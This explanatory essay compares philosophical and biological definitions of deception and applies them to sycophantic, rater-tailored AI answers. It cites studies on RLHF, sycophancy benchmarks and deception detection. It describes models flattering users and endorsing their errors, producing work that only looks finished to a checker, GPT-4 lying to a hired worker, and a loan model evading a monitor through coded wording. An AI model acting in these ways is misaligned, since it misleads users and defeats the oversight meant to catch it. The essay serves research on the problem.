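# Intentional, Functional and Causal Definitions of Deception, and How They Classify AI Answers Tailored to Human Raters

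## What are rater-tailored answers, and what is in dispute about them?

An AI system's answer is rater-tailored if its content depends on what the person judging it will approve of, beyond what the question and the evidence call for. Most examples come from chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which may go along with a user's factual mistake or heap praise on a student's dull essay. Researchers usually call this sycophancy. Some also call it deception, while others object that deception requires a purpose and that an assistant may flatter without one.

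The rater is whoever's judgement is used to train or score the system. This is often a paid crowd-worker, but it can also be a user who clicks a thumbs-up button or an AI model that stands in for a person.

### How training on human approval works

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned to continue text. Developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and then on people's judgements of its own answers. The name for this later stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

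1. Crowd-workers read several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a second model, the reward model (or preference model), to those choices. It gives every answer a score, and the scores should predict which answer a person would pick.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

In the common Bradley–Terry version, the difference between two answers' scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. The chance that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer scores a point higher, its chance is about 73%.

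In the last step developers want high scores, but they also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to that trade-off, in which the trained model gives each answer with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and that agreement scores one point higher than correction. The trained model then agrees 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 65% at $\beta = 2$. If correction scored one point higher instead, agreement would fall to about 8% at $\beta = 1$. If the starting model never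 agreed with the claim, training would have no agreement to amplify.

That formula has no term for truth. Truth affects it only to the extent that raters recognise true answers and prefer them.

### Why a pleasing answer can beat a true one

Human raters and preference models do not always prefer a correct answer to one that agrees with a mistake. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and three kinds of reply, written by a model or by people: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The preference model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also mostly chose the explained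 correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a stress test, since each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the workers could not look anything up. It shows what raters can reward when someone searches hard for a convincing falsehood, as heavy optimisation in effect does, rather than what they reward in typical labelling.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia report a less extreme result. They took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled many answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more answers made sycophantic agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

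Human judgements account for less of this tailoring than people used to think, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026). For three collections of human comparisons, they calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the pair, minus how often it was the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the gap also came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

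The averages hide some troubling cases, though. When users made invalid claims about morality or personal conflicts, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that when the users in a dataset are mostly correct, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement, but a model trained on their ratings can still learn that agreeing is rewarded.

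The best-known failure in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the answers had become too flattering. OpenAI wrote the following month, in *expanding on sycophancy*, that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the company's view that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal. The raters were users, often judging replies to their own ideas. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture, but have not tested, that this is worse than using independent raters, because a person who shares the mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it.

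### Sycophancy, opinion matching and flattery

Broadly defined, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. It includes opinion matching, where the model voices the view that the user holds or seems likely to hold, and flattery, where it praises the user or the user's work more than is warranted.

The phrase "at the expense of" excludes a model that agrees with a user who is correct. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy, all of which must hold: the user gives some cue about what they believe or how they see themselves, the answer shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the answer epistemically worse, for instance by leaving a shaky premise unexamined. The answer need not contain a factual error. A model that changes its answer because the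 user supplied good evidence is not sycophantic under this test, and neither is one that is merely kind.

Not everyone uses "sycophancy" this way. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word applied to behaviours as different as giving in on a point of fact and softening criticism to spare someone's feelings. Most of the papers (44) dealt with open agreement on checkable claims, while 12 dealt with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and only one with quieter signs of deference to the user's competence. Two benchmarks that claim to measure sycophancy also gave opposite results for Google's Gemini. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives in to factual rebuttals, ranked it the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice, ranked it the least.

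Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Some 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. Switching from a correct to an incorrect position after user pushback had the highest mean rating, 2.13, and unwarranted praise got 1.74. Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings got only 0.39, and opinions on it varied widely. The average over all 106 experts was very stable (a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), but the reliability for a single expert was only 0.18, so one researcher's ratings are a poor guide to another's.

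Some of the dispute is about the word "sycophancy". In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace it to ancient Athens, where a *sukophantēs* was someone who used false accusations for personal advantage. They argue that because of this history the word implies calculation and human motives, and they suggest "agreeableness bias" for studies that never check how people perceive the answers. Modern dictionary definitions still imply bad motives. Those that Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* include insincere praise and flattery for gain.

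When Rehani and colleagues were developing a questionnaire for rating chatbots, they removed the items on whether the chatbot seemed sincere or natural because these bore no consistent relation to the others. The remaining items covered uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. So people can rate a chatbot as sycophantic without any settled view of whether it means what it says. This finding concerns how people perceive chatbots and leaves open whether the chatbots are insincere.

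### Four test cases

Rater-tailored output is broader than sycophancy, because an answer can be tailored to win approval without agreeing with or praising anyone. Four cases cover most of the range.

1. **The political view.** A user mentions her job, her age and her home town, then asks whether the government should raise taxes on the rich. The model voices the opinion it expects someone like her to hold. With a different self-description it would have voiced the opposite one. Researchers have tested this since 2022 by placing a short invented biography before a question. There is no agreed right answer to compare the reply with.
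2. **The factual error.** A user says he thinks the answer is such-and-such, though he isn't sure. He is wrong, and the model endorses his answer. Asked the same question neutrally, it gets it right. Current models still do this, although Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that approval explains it, since the effect hardly changed when the prompt stated that the user would never see the answer.
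3. **The weak essay.** A student writes that she has worked hard on an essay and asks for comments. The essay is poor and the model calls it strong. Sharma and colleagues tested a version of this by adding a line such as "I wrote" the text, or "I really like" it, to an otherwise identical request for feedback.
4. **The unfinished work.** Someone asks a model to clean up a large spreadsheet and then checks the result by looking at the first few pages. Those pages are perfect and the later ones are a mess. Ajeya Cotra raised the general worry in 2021, that training on human judgement may produce work that appeals to the evaluator and is actually flawed.

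The cases differ in ways that matter for classifying them. The factual error is a plain falsehood, and there is also a sign that the model can produce the truth. The political view may contain no false sentence; if the user is misled, it is perhaps about whether she has heard an independent opinion. Praise for an essay is a judgement of quality, on which honest readers differ. The spreadsheet can mislead without any statement, because the person checking it draws the wrong conclusion from how it looks.

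In all four cases, suppose an observer knows what the model produced, what it would have produced for a different user or checker, and roughly how its developers trained it, but knows nothing about what went on inside the model.

### The dispute

Two shop assistants each tell a customer that a coat suits him, when it doesn't. The first has looked at the coat and thinks it is too tight, but wants the sale. The second has earned commission on compliments for twenty years and now compliments every customer who turns to the mirror, without forming any view of the coat. Both customers leave with the same false belief, and both assistants earn the same commission. The first assistant has deceived his customer. Whether the second has depends on whether deception requires something to be true of the speaker's mind, or only that the hearer is misled and the speaker gains.

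Training on human approval could in principle produce a model that represents what the reader will come to believe and chooses its words to produce that belief, or one that merely has a habit of agreeing. The score $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, so the two models get the same score if they give the same answers. You therefore cannot tell which kind a system is from the fact that it learned from human approval.

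Writers on sycophancy disagree about whether it is deception. According to Ye and colleagues, early work in AI safety often treated it as strategic or deceptive. Most recent studies drop that assumption, and Ye and colleagues drop it too because experiments can seldom observe intent. They also note that a 2026 taxonomy by Shi and colleagues still counts sycophancy as a form of deception because the answers may leave users with false beliefs. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the withdrawn update, described the answers as overly supportive but "disingenuous". Taken literally, that word implies that the model did not mean what it said, but OpenAI was explaining a badly weighted feedback signal and probably had no such theory in mind.

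Three kinds of definition make the dispute more precise. Under an intentional definition, a sender deceives only if it intends to cause a belief that it thinks is false. Under a functional definition, a sender deceives if its signals systematically cause false beliefs that benefit the sender, regardless of its mental states. A causal-model definition also requires intent, but expresses it in a graph of decisions and outcomes. Belief and intent are identified from how the system would adapt if parts of that graph changed, for example if the outcome were fixed in advance.

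## What does deception require if it requires intent?

Philosophers developed the intentional definition for people, and AI researchers later borrowed it. In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Mahon gives what he calls the traditional definition, which is that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. This is narrower than the dictionary definition, which covers anything that causes a false belief. Under the dictionary definition, a white wall lit by a red lamp deceives everyone who thinks the wall is red.

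A shop assistant who thinks a coat is too tight but praises it anyway meets the traditional definition of deception. One who compliments every customer out of habit fails at least two of its conditions.

### The conditions one at a time

Deception requires success, so someone who tries to mislead you and fails has only attempted it. If the student with the weak essay doesn't believe the assistant's praise, the assistant hasn't deceived her, even if it meant to. You can't tell from a transcript alone whether she believed it.

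The belief also has to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. Ibbieta has lied to them without deceiving them about where the comrade is.

The deceiver must also disbelieve what the victim comes to believe. This condition excludes honest mistakes, but it may exclude too many other cases. Suppose Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in and convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is actually dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson thinks that Michael deceives her, so he requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. Mahon doesn't think the example forces this change. The difference matters for AI because a model that praises an essay may have no opinion of it, like the habitual shop assistant with his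 coats. Such a model can't deceive anyone about the essay's quality under the traditional condition, but it can under Carson's if it intends the student to believe the praise.

The last condition is intention. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi has caused a false belief by accident, so on the traditional definition she hasn't deceived him. Philosophers who accept that definition tend to say she misled him, because they use "mislead" for both intentional and accidental cases.

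Mahon has also defended the condition that the deceiver must produce evidence and the victim must believe because of it. Andrew deceives Ben if he uses a book of fake proofs to convince him that there are vampires in England, but not if he causes the same belief by operating on Ben's brain. Rater-tailored output easily meets this condition, since an answer is evidence, and so are the tidy first pages of a spreadsheet.

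### Lying is something else

On the traditional account, you lie if you tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but you deceive someone only if they fall for it. Deception doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. In another example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. Philosophers call a misleading truth like this a palter.

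Some philosophers also deny that a liar must intend to deceive. Carson imagines a student who cheated but tells the dean he didn't, because the dean punishes only those who confess. The student isn't trying to convince the dean, and may even be pleased that the dean knows. For AI systems, though, deception without lies is the more pressing concern, as in the example of the half-tidied spreadsheet.

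### New false beliefs and old ones

Opinion matching doesn't fit the traditional wording well. The user already believed the wrong answer before he wrote to the model, so the model didn't cause his belief.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 article "The Intent to Deceive", as Mahon reports it, counts it as deception to cause someone to continue in a false belief that the person would have given up "but for the act" of the deceiver. Mahon adds that it may be enough if the person would have been more likely to give it up without that act. Carson's definition has a similar clause about persisting in a belief.

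A lot then depends on what you compare the model's answer with. If the model had corrected the user, he would probably have dropped his mistaken belief, especially as he said he wasn't sure. If it had given no answer, he might well have kept the belief. "But for the act" most naturally means no answer, and by that measure the endorsement may have done little except make him surer. Mahon's looser wording fits this case better, because a user who has just been told he is right is less likely to check.

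Chisholm and Feehan also distinguish causing a result from allowing it. On their view, you can deceive someone "by omission", by letting him acquire a false belief or keep one he already has, as adults do with children who believe in Santa Claus. They call it "negative" deception when you make someone lose a true belief or keep him from getting one. You can cause or merely allow each of these four results, so they count eight kinds of deception.

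Mahon doubts that the negative kinds are deception. Deceiving people means making them mistaken, and a person who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is isn't mistaken, unlike one who thinks it is Riga. This distinction is hard to apply to feedback on an essay. An assistant that leaves out the essay's worst flaw keeps the student ignorant of it, but if she takes the silence to mean there is no such flaw, she is also mistaken. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, quotes a test of Carson's for such cases. Withholding information can be deception if someone has promised it, has a professional duty to give it, or has led others clearly to expect it. A student who asks for comments expects to hear about the flaws.

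### Meaning to mislead and knowing that you will

Despite the title of their article, Chisholm and Feehan don't require an intent to deceive. Their broadest definition covers anyone who causes or allows the false belief. Mahon lists Demos, Fuller, Adler and Gert as also allowing inadvertent or mistaken deception. He lists Linsky, van Horne, Barnes, Carson, Saul and Faulkner as ruling it out. Cohen calls the view that deception can be inadvertent a minority one, but Mahon lists five works that accept it and six that reject it. Joseph Ellin takes a middle position. According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, he holds that deception can be inadvertent, but that a deliberate deceiver must want someone to draw a false conclusion.

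Wanting a result is more than expecting it. A dentist knows that the drill will hurt, but she doesn't drill in order to hurt, and if the patient felt nothing her plan would have gone just as well. You can ask the same about a false belief: if the hearer hadn't formed it, would the speaker's plan have failed? (Causal-model definitions make a formal test out of this question.)

Suppose a model has plans and wins approval by giving students' essays undeserved praise. If the students approve because they believe the praise, their false belief is the means to their approval, and a model that relies on that belief intends it. But students may approve because praise is pleasant to read, even when they discount it. Any false belief is then a side effect, which the model could foresee without intending.

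People's intuitions about particular cases don't neatly follow the line between intended and unintended false beliefs. In one of Cohen's cases, Paul sets out to make Mary like him, and she picks up some false beliefs that he never aimed at. Cohen says that Paul manipulates her but doesn't deceive her, as the traditional definition predicts. In another case, Nicole asks her neighbour Isaac, who has had a stroke, to build her a shelf. She does need one, but her real reason is to restore his confidence, and she expects him to think that she just wants help. Cohen says that Nicole doesn't deceive Isaac either, even though he thinks she causes the false belief intentionally, because she told the truth about the shelf and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives.

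Another case is Larry, who makes up beautiful stories for pleasure and doesn't care what effect they have. Cohen counts him as a deceiver because he knowingly tells falsehoods where people expect the truth. Read strictly, the traditional definition should not count him as one, since he isn't trying to make anyone believe anything. A model that knew its praise was false and didn't care whether the student believed it would be in Larry's position.

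### How AI researchers changed the definition

In *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, defines strategic deception as an attempt "to systematically cause a false belief in another entity", made "in order to accomplish some outcome".

Apollo Research's definition has no success condition, because an attempt is enough. It also doesn't explicitly require the deceiver to disbelieve the claim, partly because someone who thinks a claim is probably false, without being certain, can still deceive with it. A phrase about accomplishing an outcome replaces the word "intentionally". Apollo Research considers the two wordings "nearly identical in theory" but the one about outcomes "much clearer to determine in practice".

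The change probably doesn't make things much clearer. A stick insect looks like a twig in order to avoid being eaten, and biologists can say so without supposing that the insect wants anything. Training shapes a model somewhat as natural selection shapes an insect, so "in order to" might describe only what training rewarded. The word "attempting" does exclude the insect, but whether a language model is attempting something is about as hard to establish as whether it intends it.

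Apollo's examples show that it has the stronger sense in mind. They include a politician who lies consistently to gain power, and GPT-4 lying to a hired worker so that he would solve a captcha, a test meant to keep bots out. A pathological liar with no coherent aim doesn't count, so Larry is excluded again. Sycophancy may or may not count, depending on what drives it. A model may pick it up from its training data, as it might pick up a gender bias, and Apollo wouldn't call that strategic deception without evidence that the sycophancy furthers some goal. But its appendix describes a model whose final goal is to seem aligned, that is, to seem to have the goals its designers intended. Apollo calls this case "basically akin to sycophancy" and counts it as strategic deception.

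Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt much the same definition and fit it to a scale from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, such as the stick insect's camouflage, which it can't switch off. Smith and colleagues use "conditioned deception" for both instinctive reactions to an animal's surroundings, such as an opossum playing dead when it feels threatened, and learned behavior. For example, a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, where it plays instead of relieving itself. The highest level includes the poker player who bluffs because of what the bluff will make her opponent think.

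They suggest classifying the dog by how it responds when its owner becomes visibly sceptical. If it keeps whining regardless, it has probably learned a routine and isn't tracking what the owner believes.

Smith and colleagues discuss a loan-assessment experiment by Farquhar and colleagues whose setting is closer to human rating. Training rewarded a model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't detect. The model may have planned this, or it may have acquired a reflex for writing harshly about some nationalities without any notion that a monitor existed. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex because the training task was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed.

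They leave sycophancy itself out of their study. They argue that developers can measure it from behaviour and probably train it away, whereas a model that deceives strategically might work against the measurement.

### Can a language model believe or intend anything?

Under all these definitions, a language model can deceive only if it can have beliefs and intentions, or at least make attempts. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, partly because they disagree about what beliefs are in people.

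Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to explain what it does. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, summarises how other philosophers apply this view to chatbots. We already say that ChatGPT understood a question or admitted a mistake, and avoiding such talk is awkward. Describing its network weights is also less useful for most purposes, just as describing neurons is a poor way to explain why your friend went to the shops.

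This test may be too easy to pass. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that all viable theories of this sort give beliefs and desires to language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act. On some versions, thermometers may have them too. Some interpretationists therefore require a system to meet background conditions before they attribute beliefs and desires to it based on its behaviour.

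The opposite worry is that chatbots behave too inconsistently to count as having intent. A model may accept a claim in one conversation and reject it in the next. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive of this, but the data overall inconclusive.

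Sycophancy complicates this argument. A model that tells one user it supports higher taxes and tells another it opposes them probably doesn't have a belief about taxes. But it consistently agrees with people, so an interpretationist might conclude that it wants to please them. A habit of agreeing would also explain this consistency, however, and an interpretationist who prefers simpler explanations would attribute only the habit to the model.

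Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that this is probably the majority view in the field.

The evidence that language models represent the world internally is fairly good. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a small separate model that takes another model's internal activity as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and its error rate was 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite studies in which a model's outputs depend on such internal states. They conclude that language models represent the world, but that having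 beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and it remains in question whether the models have these.

Other researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true. Thormann cites Herrmann and Levinstein's warning that these probes may instead detect something that correlates with truth in the training text, such as social acceptability. In research on flattery, such a probe could indicate that a model believed its compliments when it didn't, because praise is usually socially acceptable.

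Role play raises a different difficulty, because the beliefs and desires may belong to a character the model is playing. In an example that Smith and colleagues take from MASK, a test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a security incident there, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions for itself ("I snap to attention") and assured the President that all was well. MASK would score that answer as dishonest, but an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience.

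When Smith and colleagues asked models to stop role-playing after MASK prompts, they almost always did. It was much harder to undo a prompt telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. The researchers infer that this prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If a user's stated opinion can change a model's beliefs in the same way, a model that endorses the user's mistake may believe it for as long as the conversation lasts. The model would then not meet the disbelief condition.

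Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more radical objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a chatbot makes no statements and so can't lie. It might still be able to deceive, since Kant's man with the bag deceives without saying anything. Goldstein and Levinstein also treat meaning and psychology as separate questions. Someone who reads French aloud phonetically, without knowing the language, may not mean anything by the sounds, but she still has beliefs and desires.

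### Thormann's substitute for belief and desire

Thormann tries to get around this dispute by asking for less than genuine belief and desire. He also wants to avoid purely behavioural definitions, which he thinks count some honest errors as deception. His paper is work in progress, so the details may change. It defines "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" (the g is for "generalized") by the part they play in guiding behaviour. Write $B(p)$ for a system's g-belief that $p$ and $D(q)$ for its g-desire that $q$. The states must meet two conditions:

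1. Together, $B(p)$ and $D(q)$ have the function of producing behaviour that would tend to make $q$ true, given $p$.
2. They can vary separately. With a sufficiently different g-belief and the same g-desire, or the other way round, the system is set up to behave differently.

A state has this function if it exists because it was useful in this way, whether in evolution, in training or to a designer. It can still malfunction, so g-beliefs can be false.

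A thermostat has g-beliefs and g-desires. When it is set to 20 degrees in a room at 18, it g-believes that the temperature is 18, g-desires that it be 20, and turns the heating on. If the reading rises to 22, or someone lowers the target to 16, it turns the heating off. A table has neither, because although its four legs keep it steady so that people can sit at it, it couldn't do anything else in other circumstances. An opossum's death-feigning doesn't show g-beliefs or g-desires either, if the animal does it whenever it perceives a predator. A single state could both register the predator and trigger the response, with no separate belief-like and desire-like parts to recombine.

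On Thormann's definition, a system $E$ strategically deceives another agent $A$ if and only if:

1. $E$'s behaviour causes $A$ to g-believe something false, $p$, or keeps $A$ from coming to g-believe the truth.
2. $E$ g-believes that $p$ is false.
3. The behaviour comes about because $E$ g-desires that $A$ have the false g-belief (or lack the true one) and g-believes that this behaviour will have that effect.

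If $A$ is a person, ordinary belief can replace g-belief. The thermostat can't deceive anyone, because it has g-beliefs only about temperature and none about what others believe. A more capable system might be able to deceive within a narrow field. Thormann imagines an AI that learns from many games which moves will make an opponent believe something false, and picks those moves when the false belief would help it win. The opossum might count as deceiving only if it adjusted its performance to what a particular predator was disposed to believe. Thormann treats sycophancy the same way. It may be just a conditioned response, learned because contradicting users earns bad ratings, but it could be strategic if the model flexibly adapts it to what each user is ready to believe.

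The second half of the first condition covers a user who was already wrong, because a model that endorses his mistake may keep him from learning the truth. It also includes cases that Mahon would call keeping someone ignorant.

The disbelief requirement is strict, however. Thormann notes that it might be useful for a model trained to satisfy users to have the false g-belief that all their ideas are brilliant. Such a model would constantly mislead people about their ideas, but this wouldn't be strategic deception, because the model would g-believe its own praise. A model with no view of the essay wouldn't be strategically deceiving the student either, although it would meet Carson's weaker condition. A model that g-believes that its praise will mislead the student, but g-desires only her approval, meets only half of the third condition. This is the earlier distinction between intending and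 foreseeing, in terms that might apply to a machine.

Thormann concedes that his definition isn't right for people, or for any AI that has genuine beliefs and intentions, since some unintentional human behaviour might satisfy it. He offers it for systems that may not have such states. He also doesn't think anyone has yet shown that a language model fully meets it. The closest evidence he cites is a study by Zhu and colleagues, who gave a model short stories and found that a probe could identify the main character's beliefs from the model's internal activity. But to meet the definition, a model would have to represent what its own answer will lead its reader to believe, and that representation would have to help determine the answer.

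## What does deception require if only effects and benefits count?

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of females in another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the *Photinus* males that respond. A firefly presumably has no notion that males believe anything, so it can't intend to give them a false belief, and under an intentional definition it doesn't deceive them. Biologists still call this deception because they use a functional definition, which depends on the signal's effects and benefits rather than the sender's mind. Several AI researchers have adopted this approach because there is no agreement on whether chatbots have minds.

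### Deception in animals

The version that AI researchers have borrowed comes from Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*. They started from an older definition by Mitchell, on which an animal deceives another if the other responds to a signal in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant X, and X isn't the case. Mitchell saw the trouble with this himself. An animal that gives an alarm call by mistake deceives everyone who runs away. Searcy and Nowicki solve this by adding a benefit to the sender. For them, deception occurs when:

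1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and is appropriate if Y means X.
3. X is not the case.

In the firefly's case, Y is the flash and X is the presence of a *Photinus* female. The male sees the flash, which meets the first condition. He then flies towards it, which meets the second, because this would be the right response if a *Photinus* female were there and it gives the *Photuris* a meal. The third condition is met because no *Photinus* female is there.

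Searcy and Nowicki infer a signal's meaning from behavior, not from the sender's mental states. A signal means X if senders usually produce it when X is the case and receivers respond as if X were the case. A false flash therefore gets its meaning from real *Photinus* females, which flash the same way. The sender benefits if the response increases the representation of its genes in later generations. A false alarm does the same harm and brings the same benefits whether or not the caller can form an intention, so Searcy and Nowicki treat mental states as largely irrelevant to their subject.

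Deceptive flashes can't become too common. If males did better by ignoring the flash altogether, natural selection would favour males that ignored it, and the deception would stop working. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, expect signals at evolutionary equilibrium to be reliable on average, meaning that a receiver does better overall by responding to them. A fair number of signals can still be false. Similarly, a mostly accurate chatbot could mislead its users, who would keep trusting it because it is usually accurate.

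The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a more mathematical definition, which Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out in detail. The information that a signal $m$ carries about a state of the world $q$ is

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}.$$

Suppose a male firefly has a 10% chance of finding a *Photinus* female in any given bush, and an 80% chance if he sees the flash there. The flash then carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information about her presence. If the bush contains a *Photuris* instead, the flash has made something false more probable, which Skyrms calls misinformation.

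By this measure, even an honest flash carries some misinformation, because it also raises the chance that a *Photuris* is in the bush when none is there. Misinformation is too common to count as deception by itself. Skyrms also requires that the sender send it systematically, and that it benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

Searcy and Nowicki don't require any harm to the receiver, and they seem to be right. Artiga and Paternotte describe Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie. Afterwards Yeroen limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp made Nikkie leave him alone, you'd call it deception without first working out whether Nikkie would have gained from attacking again.

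### The same definition for AI

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applies Searcy and Nowicki's three conditions to an AI sender and a human receiver, but also counts the withholding of a signal as something the receiver can register. Searcy and Nowicki had left withholding out because animals that are fighting or courting don't expect cooperation from each other. They doubted that silence was deceptive even among animals that share food. If an animal calls only when it finds more food than it can eat, it breaks no convention by keeping quiet about a small find. But people do want AI systems to cooperate with them, so Kenton and colleagues think a system can deceive by saying nothing.

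Kenton and colleagues considered treating every unreliable signal as deceptive but decided this was too broad, because it would cover a statement that was informative but happened to do the listener no good. The benefit condition also has a practical purpose. Developers can't hope to remove every error, since some are due to chance, but they may be able to change what a system gains from. The definition puts no condition on what happens to the receiver, so white lies count as deceptive. Kenton and colleagues would rather know when an AI's statements are untrue, even if the untruth does someone good.

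Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception more loosely in *AI Deception*, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. The receiver doesn't have to act. The other outcome might be winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text, so they include language models that repeat common misconceptions from their training data. They say that their definition doesn't require literal beliefs or goals, although "as a means to" sounds like it refers to intention. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, thinks that the definition arguably does attribute intentions. He also reports the reply in Park and colleagues' appendix, which is that readers needn't take the apparent attributions literally, and that belief and desire may not amount to much more than patterns of behaviour and function in any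 case.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, offer the most formal version. At time $t$, a signaller emits a signal $Y_t$. The receiver forms a belief $X_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The signal is deceptive if:

1. $A_t$ brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, which may be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect.
2. $A_t$ is a rational response to $X_t$, allowing for the limits of the receiver's rationality.
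3. $X_t$ is out of line with what the signaller believes, even if $X_t$ happens to be true.

Chen and colleagues present this as a functional definition that assumes nothing about intent. It doesn't assume intent, but its third condition requires the signaller to have beliefs. The definition would cover Sartre's prisoner, whose intended lie turned out to be true, provided he gained by it. It wouldn't obviously cover the firefly, or a model that praises an essay without having any view of its quality.

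A signaller may send many signals and shift the receiver's beliefs gradually. Chen and colleagues call this sustained deception if the beliefs keep departing from the truth in a way that increases the signaller's gain. They compare the receiver's beliefs with the facts in this case, but with the signaller's beliefs when judging a single signal. A model that sincerely argued a user into a mistake over twenty messages might therefore count as deceiving him over the whole conversation, even though none of its messages was deceptive on its own.

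Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, first sets a minimal condition for being capable of deception, then compares the systems that meet it along five dimensions. The condition, which Thormann quotes, is that the system can behave in a way that causes false beliefs (or keeps someone from acquiring true ones), and that this behaviour occurs because those false beliefs serve the system's goals. For a system to have a goal in Dung's sense, it is enough that saying so helps to explain or predict what it does.

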